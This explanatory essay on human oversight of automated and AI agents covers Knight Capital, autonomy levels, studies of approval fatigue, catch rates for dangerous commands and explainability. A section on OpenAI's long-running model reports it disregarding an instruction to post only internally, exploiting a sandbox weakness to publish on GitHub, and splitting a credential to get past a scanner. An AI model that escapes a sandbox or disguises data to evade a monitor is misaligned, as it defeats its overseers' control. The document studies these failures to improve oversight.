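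According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the router still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had originally stopped that function when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and did not retest the old function. In late July 2012 a technician installing new code missed one of eight servers. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on the old function. When orders with that flag reached the missed server on 1 August, the old function started with no counter to stop it.

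In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million.

Senior employees saw an unusually large position building up when the market opened. An internal system had already sent 97 emails, starting at about 8:01 a.m., that mentioned the router and an error in the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

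Staff took much longer to understand what was happening. The account where the trades piled up also held positions from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from, and the monitoring tool lagged under the volume. Knight had no procedure for halting the router. While it kept trading, staff tried removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused further orders to trigger the old function on those servers too.

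The router did not use machine learning, and engineers could read its code. Its autonomy and speed were enough to make human intervention fail. Investigators could explain the fault afterwards, but the people in the room needed an explanation within minutes. A system can therefore fail the test even if people can easily understand it when they have more time.

An automatic limit would not have required anyone to explain the router's behavior. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions grew by roughly $2.5 million a second on average, so a connected limit could have stopped the router almost immediately.

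### Levels of automation

Designers can choose levels of autonomy between making a system ask every time and letting it run alone. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the control of remote underwater vehicles, set out a ten-level scale that is still widely used. At level 1 a person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers many options, then a few, then one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless a person vetoes the action within a set time. From level 7 to level 9 it acts first and tells people less and less about it, and at level 10 it ignores them altogether. Microsoft's Review mode is level 5 for repairs, and its Autonomous mode is level 7.

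The veto at level 6 is worthless if the operator has too little time to use it. The American Patriot missile system has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the operator has about 15 seconds to reject one. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan judge this too short to deal with the false targets the radar was known to produce and also check whether an aircraft was friendly. In March and April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Cummings and colleagues link such incidents to problems in the automatic mode, but they also report that the army had no standard for training and that operators commonly lost track of aircraft, so more time alone might not have been enough.

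A lower level of automation is not always safer. Cummings and colleagues list loss of skill and slow human takeovers among the problems of too much automation, but too little can overload people with routine tasks under time pressure, make their work inconsistent, or bore them.

A single number also doesn't show which part of the work a machine does. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided tasks into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and proposed setting a level of automation for each. In Review mode, the server agent handles the first two stages by itself and waits for approval before carrying out a repair. This helps to explain how Amazon's advertising teams saved time while people still controlled the repairs. The first two stages are usually the safest to automate because reading a log changes nothing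 on the server, but a wrong diagnosis can still mislead the person who approves the repair.

### Five roles for the user of an agent

A scale designed for underwater vehicles is poorly suited to an agent that might spend an afternoon researching a report. Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the role the user still plays, where the user may be a person or another agent.

| Level and role | Who plans the work | How the user can intervene |
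|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user | Directs everything; the agent helps on request |
| 2. Collaborator | Both | Edits the plan and can take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3. Consultant | The agent, with the user's advice | Comments, requests changes or pauses the work, but may be unable to take over |
| 4. Approver | The agent | Responds when the agent is stuck or wants approval for a consequential action |
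| 5. Observer | The agent | Reads the logs and can shut the agent down |

To show that the level of autonomy is a design choice, Feng and colleagues keep the model, tools and request the same at every level. In their example, the user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. A user acting as a collaborator might leave the reading to the agent and do the data analysis personally. An approver might only supply a password and confirm the report's format, and an observer only receives the report.

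A level 4 agent must recognise which actions are consequential, because the user never hears about the ones it misses. The user may also approve requests without reading them. Feng and colleagues point out that a level 4 agent may be about as risky as a level 5 one when a simple approval is the only safeguard against a risky result.

At level 5, the off-switch can stop a task but can't correct it. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They think level 5 may be justified where the material is too complex for users and they would introduce errors, or where the agent works in a closed environment and can't affect anything outside it. Some researchers argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents.

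Feng and colleagues also propose that an outside body issue certificates capping an agent's level of autonomy for a particular set of tools and a particular environment. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate. To find an agent's level, testers would first let it work alone, then add human involvement step by step until its success rate reached a chosen threshold. This would measure how much help the agent needs to succeed, but a designer would also want to know how much damage it does when it fails.

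### Setting the level for each action

One agent can take both trivial and dangerous actions, so a single level of autonomy for the whole agent will be too strict for some actions and too loose for others. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, stress that whether an action can be undone depends on the action and not on who authorised it. For example, a sent email is just as hard to recall if an engineer approved it. They also separate changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts and pending records, from final submissions and payments, which may need a formal cancellation or appeal to reverse.

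Safin and Balta recommend letting an agent access and change less as its autonomy rises, because people have fewer chances to correct an agent that runs by itself. For example, an agent can scan new legislation around the clock unattended if it has only read access to its sources. One that updates official records can have much more power if a person triggers each update. Safin and Balta argue conceptually and give no formula for how much to restrict an agent.

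The server agent's actions could have settings like these:

| Action | What happens if it is wrong | Possible setting |
|---|---|---|
| Reading logs | The diagnosis may mislead someone, but nothing changes on the server | Run freely |
| Adding copies of an application | Costs build up over hours | Run and report, up to a spending limit |
| Tightening security on many storage accounts | Applications may lose access until someone restores the old settings | Change a few accounts, check them, then continue |
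| Restarting a production application | Customers lose service and perhaps unsaved orders | Ask first, unless another copy can take over |
| Emailing customers | Nobody can recall a message that someone has read | Write a draft and wait |
| Deleting a database | The data may be gone for good | Withhold the permission |

These settings suit an ordinary website. A hospital might require approval for security changes too, because a locked-out application there could delay treatment.

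A company can involve people through a checkpoint, which Safin and Balta define as a fixed pause that occurs however confident the agent is. It can also use escalation, where the agent stops when it judges that it shouldn't continue. Escalation saves people time on routine cases but fails when the agent is confident and wrong, so actions that can't be undone need a checkpoint.

*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a software team whose agent installs routine updates to outside code by itself, because the team trusts its automatic tests and security scanner to catch problems. For ordinary features, the agent has to ask the team about unclear requirements, and someone reviews the evidence at the end. Any change to the login system needs an approved plan and a review of each step. The team records these settings where everyone can see them, so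 they don't depend on individual habits.

Asking about every small step can waste people's attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. Single actions may be fine more often, which could explain some of the gap. But a plan also shows where the work is heading, so it gives a person more to disagree with.

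### What users of agents do in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is a large study of how much autonomy people grant AI agents. It draws on Claude Code sessions, which researchers can follow from start to finish, and on 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A tool call is a single action, such as running code or sending a message. To protect privacy, Anthropic's model Claude classified the data, and the researchers did not read it.

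Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude on around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. A turn is a stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed.

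That is plausible, but the reasons for interrupting make it weaker evidence of safety. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had enough help. Few of these reasons suggest that a person caught a dangerous action in time. The comparison may also mislead because people who reach 750 sessions probably differ from those who give up early, and they may attempt harder tasks.

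Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed. It also infers that existing models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Anthropic sells agents, however, and its inference concerns what a model can do more than what happens when it fails.

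Among the other companies' agents, 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, or about 8,000 actions in the sample. The percentage doesn't measure how much harm a mistake in any of them would do. About 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, but Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none, so the true figure may be lower. Human involvement was less common on the most complex tasks (67% of tool calls) than on the simplest (87%), partly because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

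The study covers a single provider, and software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls. Software is relatively easy to test before release, so lawyers or doctors may not be able to supervise agents in the same way. The researchers also saw these companies' tool calls one at a time, so they couldn't always tell a real action from a test or see whether someone reviewed the result later.

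At the time, Claude Code asked before each action by default, which probably lowered the figures for new users. Anthropic has since changed the default on several plans to an "auto mode" in which a classifier screens actions. According to Anthropic's later figures, 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

### Earning and losing autonomy

A team rarely knows how much autonomy to give an agent when it first installs one. Under graduated autonomy, an agent starts with little freedom on a type of task, gains more as evidence accumulates, and loses that freedom if the evidence turns bad. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives a reason for this approach, which is that an agent needs to be more reliable when it works alone than when it assists someone. Coding assistants became popular despite frequent mistakes because programmers were there to fix them.

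*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes giving an agent a separate level of autonomy for each skill. The agent begins by only observing. To rise through the later levels, it needs both evidence that it performs the skill well and a recorded decision by a person. It is demoted automatically when quality drops. Requiring a person's decision only for promotion is sensible because a mistaken demotion causes some delay, while a mistaken promotion can cause harm before anyone reacts.

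*Soei* (2026) specifies the evidence for deciding how much a coding agent may do without a person. At the lowest level the agent only suggests code, and at the highest it can release software unattended within a set policy. It moves up a level for a class of task when it scores well enough on a standard set of tests, and down when repeated tests or results from live use get worse, as may happen with a new version of the underlying model.

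Delegation needs its own level. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates agents that may act alone within limits from agents that may also pass some of their authority to others. Without that distinction, an engineer who lets the server agent restart one application might unknowingly let several other agents restart it too.

The main weakness of these proposals is the evidence they use to justify giving an agent more autonomy. The software team in the example relaxed its controls after routine updates ran for three months without incident. That record can't show how the agent would handle a rare fault that didn't occur in those months. The boundaries of a skill are also uncertain. An agent that has fixed fifty memory faults has earned some trust with memory faults, but it isn't always clear at first from an alert whether the fault is in the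 memory or the network.

### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

In 2026 OpenAI withdrew autonomy from one of its own models and later restored some of it. The general-purpose model was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős. A limited group inside the company was using it under monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model behaved in unwanted ways that tests before deployment had not caught.

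In one case, OpenAI had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the model instead followed the contest's rules, which asked for results on the public site GitHub. A sandbox, a restricted computing environment, should have blocked the post, but the model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted its method. OpenAI quickly closed the post but could not undo the disclosure, because other contestants had already seen the method, and six successive records cite it.

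In another case, a scanner detected an access credential and blocked the model. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them as the program ran, so the whole credential was never exposed to the scanner. It stated, to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

Setting autonomy levels action by action can miss such cases, because each step may be acceptable even when the sequence as a whole is not. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It also trained the model to retain instructions over long tasks and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it.

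OpenAI then recreated a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses low severity. One miss was a command that timed out before it could signal every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine to shut down. That rating seems too low for this command, since only luck prevented its effect. OpenAI restored limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

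The sequence resembles graduated autonomy, with a withdrawal after bad evidence and a partial return after new tests. But OpenAI chose the tests, graded the misses and made the decision itself. It published no detection rates, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the recreated situations. When the monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether it continues. The user may first have to make sense of several days' work, but the model can't do further harm during the pause.

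## Testing whether human supervisors can intervene

An engineer who supervises Microsoft's server agent in Review mode can deny any repair it proposes. This doesn't help if she fails to notice that a repair is wrong, or no longer knows the servers well enough to fix them herself. Psychologists described both problems in factories and aircraft long before AI agents existed. Recent studies have measured how often people supervising agents catch dangerous actions, and some found rates so low that designers should test human oversight before relying on it.

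### Why automation makes taking over harder

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) considered industrial plants where computers handled normal running and people dealt with whatever went wrong. Bainbridge begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much as possible. Operators keep the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and they also have to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails.

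Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice. After months of only watching, an operator who could once bring a process smoothly to a new level may overshoot and make it oscillate around the target. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. Yet operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, when they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never acquire those skills.

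Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must act as soon as an alarm sounds has no time to do this.

After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the system, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

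Even an alert operator may be unable to judge the computer's decisions. Companies often install a computer because it decides faster than a person or weighs more factors. The operator can't check each decision in time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which Bainbridge calls an "impossible task". That description is too strong for some work, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. An engineer who would need an hour to find a memory fault can confirm in a minute that memory use has been climbing since 1:30. Bainbridge's argument applies better to the mammogram reader, because a radiologist has to read the whole image again to check a low score.

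A server team could have the same problem. If the agent fixes all the routine memory faults, engineers get little practice and are woken at night only for the faults it couldn't handle. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because operators rarely have to step in. Suggested remedies include a short period of manual control in every shift, practice on simulators, and automatic systems that fail obviously. Obvious failure matters because automation can hide a fault by compensating for it, as the server agent would if it restarted a leaking application every night.

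### Trusting the machine and losing track of events

Automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, for example by approving a restart even though the logs point to a network fault. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

In one study, pilots received false automated alerts to shut off an engine. All of them did so, although they insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced the engine's power to idle. People's predictions are therefore poor evidence of how they will supervise a machine. Adding a second supervisor may not help, since another study found that teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that automated devices had failed to detect.

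A properly sceptical supervisor can still fail if she loses situation awareness, meaning she no longer perceives and understands what is going on. An engineer who joins a session after the agent has taken 200 steps may suspect that the next step is wrong, but she can't argue against that step if she doesn't know its purpose.

### Whether supervising agents weakens the supervisor

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. People have to supervise agents while the agents are running, because nobody can list every possible sequence of actions in advance. But an agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than its user can read them, and the user is also trying to get a job done, so approval becomes a habit. The user also gets less practice at the underlying task and becomes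 a worse judge of the agent's work.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer treats users' approvals as a sign of success and trains new models on them, the models may learn to produce the confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve.

There is some evidence that approval becomes habitual. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's record to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between reviewers' first tenth of reviews and their last tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. However, the agents' code may have improved, in which case approving more of it was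 reasonable. The study had no direct measure of the code's quality.

The evidence that supervising agents erodes skill is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues draw much of it from other uses of AI and automation, including early research on brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Skill loss among supervisors of agents is plausible, but its size is unknown.

The proposed remedies fall into six groups:

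- strategic friction, such as having an engineer record her own diagnosis before she sees the agent's;
- decision design, which saves approvals for actions that need judgement and groups related actions into one review;
- behavioural monitoring, which looks for signs of inattention, such as reviews that get no longer as the work gets more complex;
- training, including regular practice at the task without AI;
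- scheduling, with enforced breaks, rotation and shared shifts;
- role design, so that reviewers have the right expertise and don't benefit from approving.

Mitchell and colleagues did not test these remedies on people supervising agents, and they acknowledge early evidence that users dislike designs that reduce overreliance. Friction also slows the work. If the engineer had to write her own diagnosis for every alert, the team would lose much of the agent's benefit, so requiring this for only a sample makes more sense.

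They answer three alternative views. One is that the harm is modest and people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This reply is not decisive, because experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than beginners do, which suggests that people are adapting somewhat.

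Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the view that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but point out that explanations can be wrong, can increase misplaced trust, and only help someone who is still paying attention. Better logs would not help an engineer who has lost focus at the end of a ten-hour shift.

Others expect oversight to become obsolete as developers get better at aligning AI systems with what people want. Nobody has demonstrated this yet, and much alignment training relies on human ratings, which inattentive raters would make unreliable. That problem matters less where training uses other signals, but companies still have to decide how to supervise the agents they have now.

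### An experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that compared human reviewers with auto mode, Claude Code's automated check. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what.

Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run, because only the displayed text had changed.

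The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 of them (89.0%). The testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

Fatigue or habit may explain the decline, but can hardly explain why testers missed five out of six dangerous commands early on. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, who may have differed in other ways.

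Anthropic was testing its own product and has a commercial interest in the result. It reports that teams using auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. The setting was also artificial, because the testers weren't working on their own code and a bad approval wouldn't have harmed them. An engineer protecting her company's customer database has more reason to read what she approves, so the figure for her could be well above 13.6%.

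A catch rate also has to be read alongside a false-alarm rate, because a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures from real use, in which an earlier version of the check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of acceptable actions but missed 17% of the actions it should have stopped.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These results agree with the experiment, but users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

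### How expectations change what people catch

Other studies have found much higher catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve or reject each action individually blocked about 60% of the seven. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports that players of an informal online game about approving agents' commands caught about two-thirds of the threats.

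These figures are not directly comparable. Players of a game about threats expect them, while Yan's participants saw at most one questionable action every few minutes, described in plain language. Some may also have liked the extra help, since 30 of the 34 who approved each action let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport. Dangerous commands are probably much rarer in real work, so the 13.6% is a more realistic warning than the higher figures, though not a precise estimate.

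Yan also tested whether people do better by writing rules in advance. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who were asked to approve each action individually. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and later approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions referred to them. Participants in every group reported a high level of control, so users' feeling of control is not evidence that oversight works.

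### What a person adds to an automated check

If people and the check tended to miss different commands, using both could be much safer than using either alone. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that people approved, and people caught 6 that the check allowed. These numbers and the totals are enough to calculate the full overlap.

| | Person caught it | Person missed it | Total |
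|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Check caught it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check missed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Between them, the person and the check caught 943 commands. Adding the person to the check raises the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, which is about one more command caught in every 175.

If their errors had been independent, the combined rate would have been higher:

*1 − (share missed by people × share missed by the check) = 1 − (0.864 × 0.110) ≈ 90.5%*

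People caught 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed. If the two were independent, these shares would be the same. Some commands were probably hard for both to recognise. The difference is only about ten commands, so it is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the hope that people will reliably catch what the software misses.

The 89.6% figure depends on people reviewing as they did in the experiment. An engineer who sees only the two or three riskiest commands of the day might read them more carefully. She would also need a way other than the check to identify risky commands, because the 116 missed commands were the ones the check allowed.

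### Replacing the reviewer with a second inscrutable system

An automated check can pass the time test when a person can't, because it can assess a command before it runs, even when no one is awake. It also spares people dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, most of them trivial. The experiment gives good reason to use one for routine commands.

The company then depends on two systems whose reasoning its staff can't follow. When the check wrongly allows a command, nobody may know until the damage appears, which is Bainbridge's problem of the alarm that fails unnoticed. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that auto mode would have let through 11% of dangerous commands. Two tired engineers will often overlook different things, but every copy of the check may allow the same kind of bad command in thousands of companies.

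The check may also lack information that the user has. scalex.dev gives the example of a command that reads a settings file on a programmer's computer. This is fairly harmless if the programmer keeps passwords and access keys elsewhere, but exposes them if they are in that file. Ji and colleagues tested an earlier version of auto mode on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the scope or risk was not. Yan notes that it let some actions through. A human reviewer can know what the user meant only if the reviewer is the user and the request shows what the command will affect.

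Handing control back to a person is awkward too. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The user, who may not have been paying attention for an hour, then has to take over a session that is going badly, like the plant operator summoned by an alarm.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That is sensible if someone sets aside time to examine one important change, but Anthropic's own experiment suggests that clicking through a series of prompts would add little. EU law will also require companies using high-risk systems in the EU to have human oversight once the relevant duties apply, however good their automated checks are.

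### Approving plans and approving actions

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions. If people scrutinise plans more closely, a designer could have the system ask for fewer approvals and ask for them earlier. A plan to move a database shows which data will move and in what order, while a request to run one command in the middle of the move may be impossible to judge on its own.

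The 39% does not measure how often users catch dangerous steps, because they may reject a plan for being too ambitious or missing the point and still overlook a dangerous step in it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. OpenAI's long-running model, which got around its sandbox to post results in public, shows why that assumption is dangerous. Something therefore has to check that the agent's actions stay within the approved plan, and software is better suited to that repetitive task than a person.

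People who supervise an agent carefully at one stage may not do so at another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, did this more often than others. The survey relied on volunteers' own reports and can't explain the pattern, but it gives little reason to think that warning staff about incidents will be enough to prevent careless approvals.

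The design of the permission request also matters. *Let the Agent Do It? (2026)*, which examined how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends showing an action's consequences and whether it is reversible. It also recommends separate ways to refuse a single action and to rule out a whole approach. Without the second option, an engineer who refuses a command to delete a file may soon be asked to approve a different command that deletes the same file. The paper also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Designers should consider this before offering a "don't ask again" button, since Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either clicked one for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks.

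### How to test oversight before relying on it

Designers can test whether oversight works by planting errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, and counting how many the supervisor misses. The approval rate alone isn't enough, because nobody knows how many of the approved actions were bad. For the server agent, a test would occasionally replace the text of a repair request with a harmful instruction, such as deleting a backup, and make sure that approving it has no effect.

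The test conditions should match real use. The engineers who will do the job should take the test on their own systems, and some of the planted errors should come at night or late in a long session. Engineers should know that the company plants errors, but not when. The test should also count how many good repairs they refuse, since someone who refuses every repair will catch every planted error.

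A few successes are weak evidence that a team is reliable. A team that misses one dangerous request in ten would still catch 20 out of 20 about one time in eight. Catching 60 out of 60 is much stronger evidence, since even a team that misses one in twenty would do so less than 5% of the time. But keeping planted errors as rare as one request in 200 means that a test with 60 of them needs 12,000 requests. Most teams will have to pool results from several engineers or plant errors more often, and frequent planting probably makes people more alert than they will be once the test ends.

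Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Revealing each planted error right after the test reduces that risk, because engineers can then tell it from the agent's own mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues add that managers could use the results to judge staff. A company that wants reliable data should use missed errors to change shifts, training or the design of requests, and keep them out of performance reviews.

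Intervening involves more than catching a bad request, so the team should also rehearse a takeover on a copy of its live system. In the rehearsal, an engineer who hasn't been following the agent has to notice the fault, work out what the agent has done, stop it and restore service, while a colleague times each step. A rehearsal might have shown Knight Capital, without risking money, that it had no procedure for halting its router.

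If the engineers are too slow or miss too much, the company can simplify the requests, automate the stop, or give the agent less freedom. It should then repeat the test, because a new alert or a shorter shift may not help as much as expected. Bainbridge considered a reliable automatic response necessary for failures that develop within seconds, whatever it costs, and thought the plant should not be built if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

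## Deciding how far people must understand the system

How much understanding a designer should require depends on who needs it and what they need it for. An engineer can refuse a bad repair only if she understands enough to see that it is bad. She needs to know whether memory use is really climbing and what a restart would interrupt, but not how the server agent's language model arrived at the proposal. A developer who wants to find out why the agent keeps recommending restarts for network faults needs to know far more about the model.

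### What each person needs to know

Suppose a bank uses a model to assess loan applications and turns someone down. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), the model's developers want to know whether it works as intended and complies with equality law, while the applicant is more likely to ask whether the bank treated her fairly and what she could do differently next time. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, adds that she may need to know how the bank reached the decision in order to challenge it. Seeing the model's weights would not answer any of these questions for her. If the bank explained that her debts were too high for her income, that would answer one of them, but the developers would learn almost nothing from it about how the model treats everyone else.

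| Person | Task | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer approving a repair | Refuse a bad one | Evidence she can check, and what the repair will affect |
| Radiologist | Decide whether to call a woman back | Where the software tends to be wrong, and for which kinds of image |
| Developer | Find and remove a fault | Which inputs and which parts of the model produce the error |
| Hospital buying the software | Decide whether to use it | Test results on similar patients |
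| Refused applicant | Correct a mistake, appeal or reapply | The facts that counted against her, and which of them she can change |

US credit law already helps applicants to some extent by requiring lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. The EU AI Act's transparency duty mainly helps the organisation that uses a system.

### Why systems are hard to understand

In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell traced opacity to three sources. As *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) summarises them, a company or state may keep a system secret, people may lack the skill to read code, or the system's mathematics may involve too many dimensions for human reasoning to follow. All three affect the mammogram-reading system. Even if its maker published everything, few patients could read the code and nobody could follow the network's calculations.

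Each source of opacity needs its own remedy. Where the people affected lack the skills to understand a system, *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) recommends better education and independent experts to advise them. Where the mathematics is hard to understand, it recommends simpler models. It describes secrecy as harder to remedy, because companies and governments have an interest in keeping it.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* distinguishes systems that nobody could understand from systems that somebody could understand given enough time. Reviewers may never have enough time if a company retrains its model every few weeks, since a new version can replace the old one before they finish. A system that rewrites its own program during use creates a worse problem, because investigators may not be able to tell afterwards which code was running.

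Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, adapt Burrell's list and add a problem that remains even when a model is easy to read. They call a model inscrutable when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that people can't work through them. Their minimum test of understanding is simulation, which means being able to work out in your head what the model would do with a given input. Four mathematical properties make this easier or harder:

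- *Linearity.* Each extra £1,000 of debt lowers a loan applicant's score by the same amount.
- *Monotonicity.* More debt never raises the score, although the size of the drop may vary.
- *Continuity.* A small change in debt never makes the score jump.
- *Dimensionality.* The model considers few enough factors for a person to keep them all in mind.

A model can pass the simulation test and still be what Selbst and Barocas call nonintuitive if its rules rest on relationships that make no sense to people. They quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagines marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to you based on the fruit you eat at breakfast. Anyone could follow that rule without being able to say why it works.

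People need a usable description of an inscrutable model's rules, and a reason for the rules of a nonintuitive one. They usually supply that reason from intuition. In a lender's model, for example, penalising missed payments seems sensible and penalising a surname seems wrong. Intuition doesn't help with a pattern that is merely strange, and much of machine learning's value comes from finding strange but real patterns. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document how they built a model, including the alternatives they rejected. This record can show that the developers took care, but it can't settle whether a bank may fairly refuse someone a loan because of a pattern nobody can explain.

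### Whether understandable models are less accurate

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues report that models with traceable logic tend to perform less well than opaque ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary. She argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, whose form the designer restricts so that people can see how they work.

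Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about a person. A model with three rules, which uses only age and the number of past crimes, is about as accurate. Complexity also creates errors of its own. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, independently of one another, the share of forms with at least one mistake is:

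*1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%*

Understanding a model can also help people improve it. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the best and worst algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again.

In a larger test, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) compared how well ten kinds of model identified people who had had a heart attack, using 442,067 people's answers to a US health survey. One was a "glass-box" model, which adds up a separate curve for each factor, plus some for pairs of factors, so that a person can inspect every curve. The researchers measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random person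 who has had a heart attack above a random person who hasn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

With all 39 survey items, every model scored about 0.89. Two of those items, an earlier heart-disease diagnosis and a chest scan, often follow from heart trouble and so reveal what the models are meant to predict. Without them, all ten models scored about 0.05 lower, between 0.8395 and 0.8440, with the glass-box model at 0.8430. The choice of survey items therefore affected scores roughly ten times as much as the choice of model.

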